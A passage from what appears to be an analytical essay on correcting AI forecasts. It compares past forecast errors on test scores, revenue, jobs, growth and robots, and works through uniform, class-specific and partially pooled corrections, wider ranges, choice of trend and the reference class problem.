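- Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.
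- Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable.

If AI caused the decline in Denmark, the decline should be larger at firms that used AI more. That pattern is absent, which suggests that something else, such as weaker demand for new graduates, may explain part of the drop. But a firm might hire fewer young people because it expects to use AI later, and a measure of current adoption would miss that.

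These studies measure what happened to employment but don't score earlier forecasts, so they don't show how far, or in which direction, those forecasts missed. Given their findings, though, it would be risky to lower every forecast of job losses just because Hinton's failed. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. That forecast is open until 2030, and the word "could" will make it hard to score even then.

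Executives and employees also disagree about how AI will affect jobs. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. At least one group is wrong about the direction, but it won't be clear which until about 2029.

### National growth

Karger and colleagues asked five groups to forecast the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5% by 2030. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term and 1.7% over the long term.

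Respondents also made forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected economic growth of around 4%, and economists alone expected 3.5%. In the same scenario, experts expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

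Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. This matters for adjustment, because correcting a forecast of AI progress upward changes a growth forecast only a little. If $p_s$ is the probability of scenario $s$ and $g_s$ is the growth rate expected in it, the overall forecast is

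$$E[g]=\sum_s p_s g_s.$$

Suppose a forecaster expects 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it. If they conclude from the record of test scores that rapid progress is 20 percentage points more likely, they have reason to raise their growth forecast by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points, from 2.5% to perhaps 2.8%. That is far less than the adjustment that forecasts of AI test scores have needed. The test scores don't help correct the 3.5% if it is itself too high or too low.

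The older estimates the study reviews haven't resolved either. The Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035, and the OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. Estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 1.3, the top of Aghion and Bunel's range. The highest is almost 19 times the lowest, so if the true effect lies in between, the lowest estimate would need to be adjusted up and the highest down.

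Some of these forecasts will be hard to score even after their dates arrive. Scoring Wharton's 1.5% will require another estimate, because nobody can observe how large the economy would have been in 2035 without AI. Anyone can score the 2.5% growth forecast for 2030 against published statistics, but it is only half a point above the usual forecast. A recession or a change in immigration could move growth by more than that in a single year.

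### Effects that haven't appeared yet

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives surveyed predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The reported lack of past effects doesn't show that this prediction is too high, because measuring the executives' forecasting error would require their predictions from three years earlier.

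How much a missing effect should count against a forecast for 2030 depends on the path the forecast implies. Suppose someone expects AI to raise output by 5% by 2030. If the effect doubles every year, it is about 0.3% in 2026, too small to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. If it has grown by the same amount each year since 2023, it is above 2% in 2026 and should be much easier to see.

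Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows the difference. Compare a forecast of a large effect by 2030 with a forecast of a small one:

$$\frac{P(\text{large}\mid\text{none seen})}{P(\text{small}\mid\text{none seen})}=\frac{P(\text{large})}{P(\text{small})}\times\frac{P(\text{none seen}\mid\text{large})}{P(\text{none seen}\mid\text{small})}.$$

A forecaster might start with even odds that AI's eventual economic effect will be large or small, and a 98% chance of seeing nothing by 2026 if it is small. If a large effect would double every year, the chance of seeing nothing by then might be 90%, and seeing nothing would lower the probability of a large effect only from 50% to about 48%. If a large effect would grow steadily, the chance of seeing nothing might be 30%, and the probability would fall to about 23%.

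The effect may not double every year, and a forecaster who always assumes that it will can explain away missing effects until the deadline. Stating the expected effect for each year in advance prevents this. Someone who predicts 5% by 2030 with annual doubling has also predicted about 1.25% for 2028, and a careful study in 2029 might find that the 2028 effect was far smaller.

Early scoring skewed LEAP's record upward, but it can skew an economic record downward. If people count an economic forecast as a failure because its predicted effect is not yet visible, they record a negative error for a question that is still open. Adjusting new forecasts by those errors would lower predictions for 2030 before anyone knows whether the earlier forecasts were wrong.

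## One shift, separate shifts or a mixture

The economic forecasts missed in both directions, as most of the other sets did. The table sorts the seven sets by who made the forecasts, when, and which kinds of question they got wrong. It leaves out questions that are still fully open, such as growth in 2030.

| Case | Forecaster group | Forecasts made | Too low | About right or mixed | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
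| Metaculus tournament | Volunteers competing for prizes | 2020–21 | Test scores | Economic indicators | Computing power, paper counts |
| Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament | Paid forecasters, superforecasters, domain experts | 2021–22 | Most test scores | Two image and video tests | Hydrogen, carbon capture |
| AI Digest survey | People who follow AI closely | Winter 2024–25 | Company revenue | Test scores | Public concern |
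| LEAP | Experts, superforecasters, the public | 2025–26 | Test scores, revenue | Use at work, time horizon | None yet |
| *AI 2027* and company leaders | Scenario writers, executives | 2024–25 | Revenue | Computing power, time horizon | A programming test, AI's speed-up of research, leaders' dates |
| Physical machines | Executives, a sceptical roboticist | 2017–26 | Waymo's growth in 2026 | Cautious dates for taxis | Self-driving cars, household robots |
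| Productivity and jobs | Programmers, economists, firms | 2016–26 | Speed-up of research at one AI company | Firms' use of AI | Programmers' time savings |

Revenue forecasts erred most consistently. All three groups that made them were too low, by factors of 1.1 to 1.9. Forecasts of test scores were too low in three cases and about right in a fourth, while SWE-bench forecasts were too high in two. The rows also deserve very different weight, because the Metaculus row is based on 69 resolved questions and the company leaders' row on a few remarks that a website picked for being bold.

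### Four explanations for the pattern

The possible causes of these differences are the kind of question, who made the forecast, whether AI progress sped up after 2024, and how far ahead people were forecasting. The best evidence comes from cases where one of these changed and the rest stayed about the same.

#### Kind of question

When one group answered several kinds of question at about the same time, its errors usually went in different directions. This happened with the Metaculus volunteers, the 2022 superforecasters and the 2025 respondents. It also happened in an older survey, whose data allow a direct test of a uniform shift. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that ten of the tasks had happened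 by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine that the researchers had expected.

Levermore evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. He then moved every date by the same factor and scored the forecasts again.

| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
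| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

Every uniform shift made the forecasts worse. Another posted version of the analysis has slightly different scores but the same ranking. The scoring is crude because it rounds each forecast to one of a few fixed probabilities. Applying the same rounding to the listed dates gives a score of about 0.25 for the last row, still worse than no change.

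Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. With his dates and rounding, multiplying the waiting time by 1.5 for only the ten game and robot tasks lowers the score from 0.21 to about 0.19. Halving the waiting time for the other 22 as well lowers it to about 0.15. A forecaster in 2016 couldn't have counted on that gain, because choosing those shifts requires knowing the outcomes.

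Games have fixed rules and a score, so a forecaster might well have grouped them with exams and shifted their forecasted dates in the wrong direction. Progress on games may also have been faster than it looks, because the survey asked when a task would be feasible, but Levermore counted only public achievements. A laboratory that could have won at Angry Birds may not have tried.

#### Forecaster group

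Different groups also made very different errors on the same subject, as the 2025 respondents and *AI 2027* did on revenue. Forecasters within a group disagree too. The median expert on LEAP expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. A correction based on the median expert would be too large for those superforecasters.

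Which group a forecaster belongs to can't explain why the same superforecasters underestimated language models and overestimated carbon capture. It seems to affect the size of an error more than its direction.

Another reason the 2025 respondents did worse on real-world effects than on tests, Epoch AI suggests, is that they had less good data to extrapolate. If so, the difference between kinds of question is partly a difference in data quality. Poor data can make a forecast too high or too low, so the right response would be a wider range or a better baseline, and a shift would help only by luck.

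#### The faster trend since 2024

Todd blamed some of his misses on a speed-up in 2024 that he wasn't sure would last. If the speed-up explains forecasting errors more generally, forecasts based on the older pace should be too low wherever progress depends on what software can do, and forecasts based on the newer pace should be about right. The LEAP results and the revenue forecasts fit this pattern. But forecasters badly underestimated MATH scores in 2021, well before the speed-up, and overestimated SWE-bench scores in 2025, after it had begun. The speed-up therefore explains at most some of the errors, and any correction for it should shrink as forecasters adopt the faster trend.

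#### Length of horizon

An error in a growth rate compounds. If a forecaster expects a quantity to grow at a rate $g$ and it grows at $g'$, both in log units per year, then after $h$ years the error in log units is

$$\ln\frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{forecast}}=(g'-g)\,h.$$

If a forecaster expects revenue to grow 2.5-fold a year and it grows 4.5-fold, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 3.2 after two, so a correction learned from one-year forecasts is too small for a five-year forecast. The error in forecasts of test scores can instead shrink over time, because scores stop rising near the maximum and forecasts that were too low catch up.

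The effect of horizon is hard to separate from the effect of question type. Most of the resolved test forecasts looked less than three years ahead, while some of the executives' car forecasts looked up to eight years ahead. Open Philanthropy's finding that horizon made no difference to accuracy covers only about two years.

The kind of question best explains the direction of the errors, because the direction changed within groups that answered several kinds at once. But the speed-up and the horizon explain why a correction learned in one period often fails in the next, and they would make any rule based on past averages less reliable.

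### The rules as formulas

A simple model shows when separate corrections beat a shared one. Measure errors in a unit that is comparable across classes, and write past error number $i$ in class $k$ as

$$e_{ki}=m+a_k+\varepsilon_{ki}.$$

Here $m$ is the average error over all classes, $a_k$ is how much class $k$ typically differs from that average, and $\varepsilon_{ki}$ is the luck on a single question. The class differences $a_k$ have standard deviation $t$, and the luck has standard deviation $s$. The ideal correction for a new question in class $k$ is $m+a_k$, which nobody knows.

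A uniform shift uses $m$, so it misses the ideal correction by $a_k$. Its average squared error is $t^2$. A class-specific shift uses the average of the class's $n$ past errors, which misses the ideal only through luck, and the luck averages out as $n$ grows. Its average squared error is $s^2/n$. Separate shifts therefore win when

$$\frac{s^2}{n}<t^2,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n>\frac{s^2}{t^2}.$$

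The break-even number of questions is high when individual questions are noisy and classes are similar, and low when classes are clearly different.

Partial pooling mixes the two corrections. Let $\bar e_k$ be the class's own average error and let $w$ be the weight on it, so that the correction is $w\bar e_k+(1-w)m$. The squared error left over is $w^2s^2/n+(1-w)^2t^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight,

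$$w=\frac{n\,t^2}{n\,t^2+s^2}.$$

With this weight, the remaining squared error is $s^2t^2/(n\,t^2+s^2)$, which is smaller than both $t^2$ and $s^2/n$. The weight is zero when there is no data, so the class gets the uniform correction. It reaches one half at the break-even point and approaches one as the amount of data increases.

#### An invented example

Errors are in natural-log units, so an error of 0.40 means the outcome was $e^{0.40}\approx1.5$ times the forecast. If $s=0.8$ and $t=0.3$, the break-even is $s^2/t^2=0.64/0.09\approx7$ questions. Suppose there are three classes, with 16 questions about tests, nine about robots and one about revenue.

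| | Tests | Robots | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past questions | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| Average error | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Weight on the class's own average | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Correction after partial pooling | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Multiply the new forecast by | 1.39 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Squared error left by a uniform shift | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Squared error left by the class average | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
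| Squared error left by partial pooling | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The overall mean, 0.17, is an average of the three class averages, with each class weighted by $1/(t^2+s^2/n)$ so that a class with one question counts for less. The tests have more than twice the break-even number of questions, so they keep most of their own correction. Revenue has only one question, so its forecast rises by 25% instead of the 82% that the question alone implies.

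The robot forecasts show a weakness of the method. Based on their own record alone, they should be lowered by about 18%, but pooling lowers them by only 3% because the results for tests and revenue raise the correction. That is reasonable if a forecaster has no prior reason to think robots are unusual. A forecaster who does have such a reason should pool robots with other things that companies have to build.

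None of the three rules removes the random variation in the new question itself. With $s=0.8$, even a forecaster who knew the ideal correction would typically miss by a factor of about 2.2, too high or too low.

#### Who argues for which rule

Lifland and Kokotajlo come closest to the uniform rule with their single speed factor, though they use it only to forecast when very capable AI will arrive. Epoch AI's argument that people who extrapolate from present systems will underestimate the effects of AI also favours a shared upward shift. Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive quickly and useful slowly would, if taken as a rule for adjusting forecasts, require different shifts for different classes of forecast.

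Kokotajlo moved his date by only one month when the single speed factor pointed to an earlier one. This resembles partial pooling with a small weight on the new evidence, although he chose the size of the shift by judgment. Cotra doesn't shift her forecasts of extreme events mechanically after a run of misses. She notes on Planned Obsolescence that in January 2026 several people whose views she respects told her that her forecasts for the year were probably somewhat too bullish. Following their advice would have made most of those forecasts worse.

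Sarma and colleagues are wary of adjusting point estimates at all. They think the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed for calibration. They advise governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, which helps a planner but not someone who has to answer a forecasting question with a number.

### The break-even in a real record

The Metaculus tournament has enough questions to estimate $s$ and $t$, in units of position in the forecast distribution. The intervals for the four category averages imply that $s$, the standard deviation of positions within a category, was about 0.26. After allowing for sampling error, $t$, the standard deviation of the four averages, was about 0.17. The break-even is therefore $s^2/t^2 = 0.067/0.030$, or between two and three questions, and every category had at least ten.

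On those figures separate corrections should have won easily. Yet when a forecaster takes the corrections from the tournament's earlier questions and applies them to its later ones, they help only with paper counts. The model assumes that a class's typical error stays the same, and in the tournament it didn't. If it drifts by an amount with standard deviation $d$ between the record and the new forecast, the class's own average leaves a squared error of

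$$\frac{s^2}{n}+d^2.$$

The category averages moved by 0.14 to 0.42 between the questions due by January 2022 and the later ones. Sampling error explains some of this, leaving a drift of about 0.23. The categories differed by less than that, 0.17, so separate shifts would not have done better than a uniform one, however many old questions were available. The estimate of drift is rough because the later averages come from as few as three questions, but it is a reason to give old errors less weight than the formula does.

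The spread between classes is even harder to estimate from a small record. The 2025 survey covers three classes (tests, revenue and public concern), and two of them have one question each. If class errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of $t$ from three classes has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to about six times it. A forecaster with so little data has to choose $t$ mostly by judgment, and should try several values to see whether the correction changes much.

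### Errors with a shared cause

The formulas also assume that chance affects each question independently, but on AI tests it doesn't. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in the 2025 survey are closely correlated across models, perhaps because the tests all measure the same underlying ability.

If the errors of any two questions in a class have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average of $n$ errors is

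$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr),$$

so the $n$ questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 questions count as $16/5.5\approx3$. More questions hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 3.3. In the invented example the break-even was seven, so with this much correlation a class's own average would never beat the uniform shift, even with a thousand questions.

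If the same correlation holds in all three classes, the weight on the tests' own average falls from 0.69 to 0.29, and the overall mean rises slightly to 0.20. The corrections become much more alike, at 0.26 for tests, 0.09 for robots and 0.25 for revenue. The forecaster would then raise the robot forecasts by 9%, even though past robot forecasts were too high.

A shared cause can also act across classes. A better model raises test scores and probably brings in customers too, which makes both kinds of forecast too low in the same year. A fall in the stock market would make forecasts in several classes too high. This correlation supports a uniform shift while the cause lasts, but it also means that errors from several classes in the same year are closer to one observation of $m$ than to several.

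A forecaster who doesn't know $\rho$ can partly allow for this by counting separate causes instead of questions. In the Metaculus tournament, that would reduce the 32 test questions to at most 13 measures. Counting years or model generations would reduce the number further, probably to two or three for everything since 2021.

### The scale of the correction

A forecaster has to choose a unit for measuring errors before averaging them. LEAP's experts missed by the same number of percentage points on two tests, but the misses look quite different on other scales.

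| Scale | FrontierMath: forecast 75%, outcome 94% | LiveCodeBench Pro: forecast 14%, outcome 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +19 | +19 |
| Outcome divided by forecast | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| Expected unsolved share divided by actual | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Log-odds | +1.65 | +1.11 |

The FrontierMath forecast was for 2030, so its error could still grow. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast looks far worse than the FrontierMath one when error is measured by ratio, but far better when it is measured by the number of unsolved problems. Log-odds treats both ends of the scale alike.

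Adding 19 percentage points to a 90% forecast gives 109%, which is impossible. Adding 1.11 in log-odds always keeps the result below 100%, taking 14% to 33%, 50% to 75% and 90% to about 96%. On the four tests of the 2025 survey that used percentages, adding the average log-odds error of 0.27 to every forecast would have cut the average miss from 10.1 points to 9.0, slightly better than raising each forecast by 9%. Both gains are small because some forecasts were too high and others too low, and a single shift can't correct both on any scale.

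A log-odds shift also assumes a ceiling of 100%, but some tests have a different one. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, but each of the seven tasks has a theoretical maximum, and Epoch AI calculates that these maximums average 1.82. Some respondents forecast more than that, apparently because they hadn't considered the limit. On SWE-bench Verified, several respondents expected scores to stop rising at around 90%. If they were right, a forecast of 88% had little room for an upward correction.

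The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic problem. People usually care about the ability behind a score, such as skill at software engineering, and a model that scores 20% isn't twice as able as one that scores 10%. The essay compares this with temperature, where 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C because 0°C doesn't mean the absence of heat.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to build a better scale by estimating the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together, as chess ratings do for puzzles and players. Combining easy and hard tests gives a longer history than any single test could. Estimated ability on the joint scale has risen in a straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates. On such a scale, an error of a given size would represent the same difference in ability at the bottom of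 a test as at the top. A forecaster would still have to convert the forecast back into a test score.

Where zero lies also matters for measures of speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, using the speed-up factor minus one because a factor of 1 means no help. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Extrapolating the factor minus one puts a factor of 20, Kokotajlo's estimate for the Automated Coder milestone, about five months away, while extrapolating the factor itself puts it about ten months away. Kokotajlo used neither result, because employees probably overestimate the help they get. He assumed a present factor of 2 and a much slower rise, which puts the date about 21 months away.

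#### Adding years or multiplying the wait

Forecast dates can be adjusted by adding years or by multiplying the waiting time. AI Impacts found that, between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Their date for full automation of all jobs moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, as Sarma and colleagues report. The two revisions are very different in years but nearly the same as shares of the waiting time, which fell from 38 years to 24 for the first and from 142 to 93 for the second, both by a little over a third.

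Whether a uniform rule looks sensible can thus depend on the scale. Moving every AI date 13 years earlier would put many of them in the past. Shortening every wait by a third keeps all the dates in the future and changes distant ones most. Levermore used factors of this kind, so a bad scale doesn't explain why his uniform shifts failed.

A plain logarithm works for revenue and time horizons. If a record mixes revenue with test scores, an analyst can use each outcome's position in its forecast distribution, but that position depends on how wide the forecaster made the range.

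### Wider ranges instead of a shift

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini thinks overconfidence is the more common fault. In November 2024, he complained in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini 2024) that people held very confident opinions about where AI was going and would have been just as confident five years earlier. He asked readers to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030, on topics from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. For quantities, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the outcome.

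Carlini (2025) published the answers in *AI forecasting retrospective* the following February, long before any outcome was due. One question was about the share of human contestants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100%", but people gave such narrow and scattered ranges that at most half can be right, whatever the outcome. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

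This reasoning doesn't require outcomes because a group's hit rate can't exceed the share of its ranges that contain the most commonly included value. If that share is 50%, ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time will contain it at most 50% of the time. If errors are bell-shaped and unbiased, the ranges would have to be at least 2.4 times as wide to reach 90%. A shift can't be learned before questions resolve, because the direction of the errors is still unknown.

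Carlini's evidence comes from individual readers of his website, and groups do better. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the typical forecaster gave dates by which each milestone had a 90% chance of being reached, and by Asterisk's count only one was missed, for the game Angry Birds. In the 2025 survey, respondents' 80% ranges held up well on most tests but badly on revenue. The need for wider ranges therefore also depends on the class of forecast, so widening every range by the same factor would repeat the mistake of the uniform shift.

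In an invented example comparing the two remedies, a class's errors average 0.4 in log units with a standard deviation of 0.8, but the forecaster gives bell curves with a standard deviation of only 0.4. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster placed on the outcome, so higher is better. The table gives the average score, omitting a constant that is the same in every row.

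| Change to the forecasts | Average log score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.58 |
| Shift by 0.4 | −1.08 |
| Widen to a standard deviation of 0.89 | −0.39 |
| Shift by 0.4 and widen to 0.8 | −0.28 |

Widening alone gains more than twice as much as shifting alone, and adding the shift afterwards gains little. But when the forecaster's curves already have a standard deviation of 0.8, shifting gains 0.13 and widening gains almost nothing. A forecaster should therefore check the width first. Widening is also safer with a small record, because it doesn't depend on guessing the direction of the next error.

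Halstead, one of the forecasters behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made a change of this kind to the group's own model. The model gave a 70% chance that AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought both figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Because he lowered only the probability of early arrival, the forecast became later as well as wider, so the change was partly a shift. He based it on possible flaws in the model rather than a record of past errors.

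### A better trend instead of a shift

Extending a trend removes the forecaster's judgment, and simple trend rules did at least as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Epoch AI considers the method more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but poor for tasks it can't yet do at all. That would make it suitable for forecasting scores on a test with a few years of results, but not for forecasting when the first useful household robot will arrive.

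The choice of trend can matter more than any correction. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), for example, describes Cotra's forecast of the time horizon for the end of 2026. In January the best model completed software tasks of about five hours half the time. The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that recent progress was faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40.

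In February METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after the previous record-holder. Cotra now expected the figure to be over 100 hours at the end of the year. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from the earlier model, released about 13 months before the end of 2026, it would reach about 18 hours by then. If it doubled every four months, the pace Todd assumed, it would reach about 48. Cotra's upward adjustment of about 20% or 30% was small compared with the gap between those two trends.

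Adjusting the level was the wrong correction because the error was in the growth rate. Putting some probability on each trend would have been better, and it produces a wide, lopsided range. The outcome may never be clear. METR's 95% interval for the February result was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. Cotra doubted that METR could write new tasks fast enough to measure the horizon at the end of the year.

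People also tend to add a slowdown to a trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. It still uses a current growth rate of five to seven times, because the forecasters expect growth to slow soon. Growth that fast can't last long, but the 2025 respondents also assumed slower growth than the companies' own records showed, and their forecasts were far too low. Anyone correcting a forecast like this upward should first check whether removing the assumed slowdown would already account for the correction.

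When a forecast is a product of several trends, past errors can show which of them to fix. Cotra's 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors, estimated when AI would become transformative by comparing the computing power that companies could afford with rough estimates of what a human brain uses. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a related model. The forecasts of spending and chip prices had been about right, but those of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more a system can do with the same computing power, had been far too low.

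A uniform shift would have moved all three components and made the two accurate ones worse. Correcting only the algorithmic component would also have moved the date of transformative AI, by an amount traceable to a measurement. This correction is possible only when forecasters publish their components, and most of the crowds and panels in the table did not.

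## Deciding which class a new question belongs to

A separate correction for each class works only if the forecaster can tell which class a new question belongs to. The choice of class can matter more than how carefully the correction was measured. For example, a forecaster who expects AI companies' revenue to reach $100 billion and wants to adjust for past errors could choose among at least four records of such errors.

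| Class | Past error | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | Outcome was 1.9 times the forecast (2025 survey) | $190 billion |
| Use of AI at work | Outcome was 1.4 times the forecast (LEAP) | $140 billion |
| AI test scores | Outcome was 1.09 times the forecast (2025 survey) | $109 billion |
| Economic indicators | Average position of 0.37 (Metaculus tournament) | $88 billion |

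The last row uses a bell curve in natural-log units with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the 37th percentile becomes the new median. The economic class has ten resolved questions, while the figure for revenue, the seemingly obvious class, comes from one question in one year.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one is used. The English logician John Venn discussed the problem in 1866, and later writers mostly treated it as a weakness of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main accounts of probability face versions of the same problem. He thought some versions of those accounts escape it, but only by imposing so few rules that they can't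 guide decisions.

Hájek's answer was to treat every probability as conditional on some description of the event. The four corrections in the table then no longer contradict each other. The forecast should rise by 90% given that the question is about AI revenue, and fall by 12% given that it is about an economic indicator. Hájek conceded that a person still has to decide which description to act on, and a forecaster faces this problem because they have to publish one number.

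More data doesn't settle which class to use, since it only makes each class's correction more precise. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but in AI forecasting the narrow classes have almost no statistics. Some narrow classes also overlap without either being narrower than the other. A forecast of Waymo's rides in Denver this winter belongs with forecasts of driverless taxis in their second year of fast growth, and also with forecasts of driverless taxis in snow. These two classes probably need opposite corrections.

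### Three schemes for sorting questions

#### Brooks's time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) blames many bad predictions on people who jump between processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| A new research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Hype spreads through the press and companies | About a year for "AI agents" |
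| A finished product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use |

He adds that a successful demonstration often starts a gold rush, in which major improvements to the same idea arrive every six months or so. People who watch this then expect mass use to come just as quickly.

The scheme implies no delay for forecasts of the next improvement to language models, but long delays for forecasts of mass use or economic change. Someone who expects a technology to reshape the economy after ten years of large-scale use would have to multiply the wait by at least five.

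It is hard to know which date to count from. Brooks dates neural networks' takeover of image labelling to 2012, and today's language models to about a decade later. Twenty years of software deployment would end in 2032 if counted from the first date and in about 2042 if counted from the second. He also chose his own examples, so they can't establish a typical duration. One of them is Linux, a free operating system that a programmer started in 1991 and Microsoft adopted in 2012.

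A reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years instead of 20 to 50. He answered that this was the usual mistake of believing that "this time is different". Some evidence supports the reader. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But trying a chatbot takes a few minutes, whereas Brooks is talking about firms rebuilding their work around new software.

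#### Methods, applications and adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort questions by stage. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates AI methods, such as language models, from the applications companies build with them and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. In a slide talk with the same title, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of an application and individuals building simple apps as an example of early adoption.

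Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies no downward correction for forecasts about methods, since they accept that methods can improve suddenly. Forecasts of applications should move later, and forecasts of adoption later still, by decades in some cases. The delay should be longest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, for example, looked accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a response to sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor did not attach probabilities to their view, so a forecaster can infer the direction of the adjustment from it but not the size.

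They also show why a question's title is a poor guide to its class. Forecasting sites need outcomes that nobody can dispute, so they define large events in terms of narrow skills. One Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" is resolved by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so it belongs in the same class as test scores. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040.

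Forecasts of how many people use AI and of how many work hours it assists also need separate corrections, because a forecaster could be right about users and far too high on hours. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

#### Impressive and useful models

Patel's remark that models become impressive quickly and useful slowly gives only two classes. The correction it implies is also unusual, because a forecaster would choose whose forecasts to use instead of shifting a number. Forecasts of impressive results would come from people who expect human-level AI soon, and forecasts of useful results from people who expect it late.

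Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects usefulness to lag. AI companies train their models separately on skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. In an earlier essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he described spending probably more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his own production work, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated them five out of ten.

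Patel and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would all lower a forecast of usefulness, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor blame how slowly organisations change. Patel blames abilities that models still lack, and a section of his December essay is titled "Economic diffusion lag is cope". If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, adoption forecasts will need much the same correction after models improve, whereas if Patel is right, the correction should disappear soon after models learn to learn on the job. Patel calls himself moderately pessimistic about the short term and extremely optimistic about the long term, so he would presumably reject lowering forecasts for 2040.

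### Five questions that are hard to place

The table applies each scheme to five kinds of question. "Leave" means the scheme gives no reason to lower the forecast or move it later.

| Question | Brooks | Narayanan and Kapoor | Patel | Past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Mass use: lower | Adoption: lower | Useful: lower | Too low |
| Time horizon on software tasks | Gold rush: leave | Methods: leave | Impressive or useful | Too low or about right |
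| AI proof of an open problem | New idea: later. Gold rush: leave | Methods: leave | Impressive: earlier | Too late, if the Navier–Stokes proof holds |
| Company declares a risk threshold crossed | No class | Methods, plus a company's decision | No class | Too low on three of three |
| Driverless share of rides | Hardware in mass use: later | Adoption where errors are dangerous: later | Useful: later | Launches too early, 2026 growth too low |

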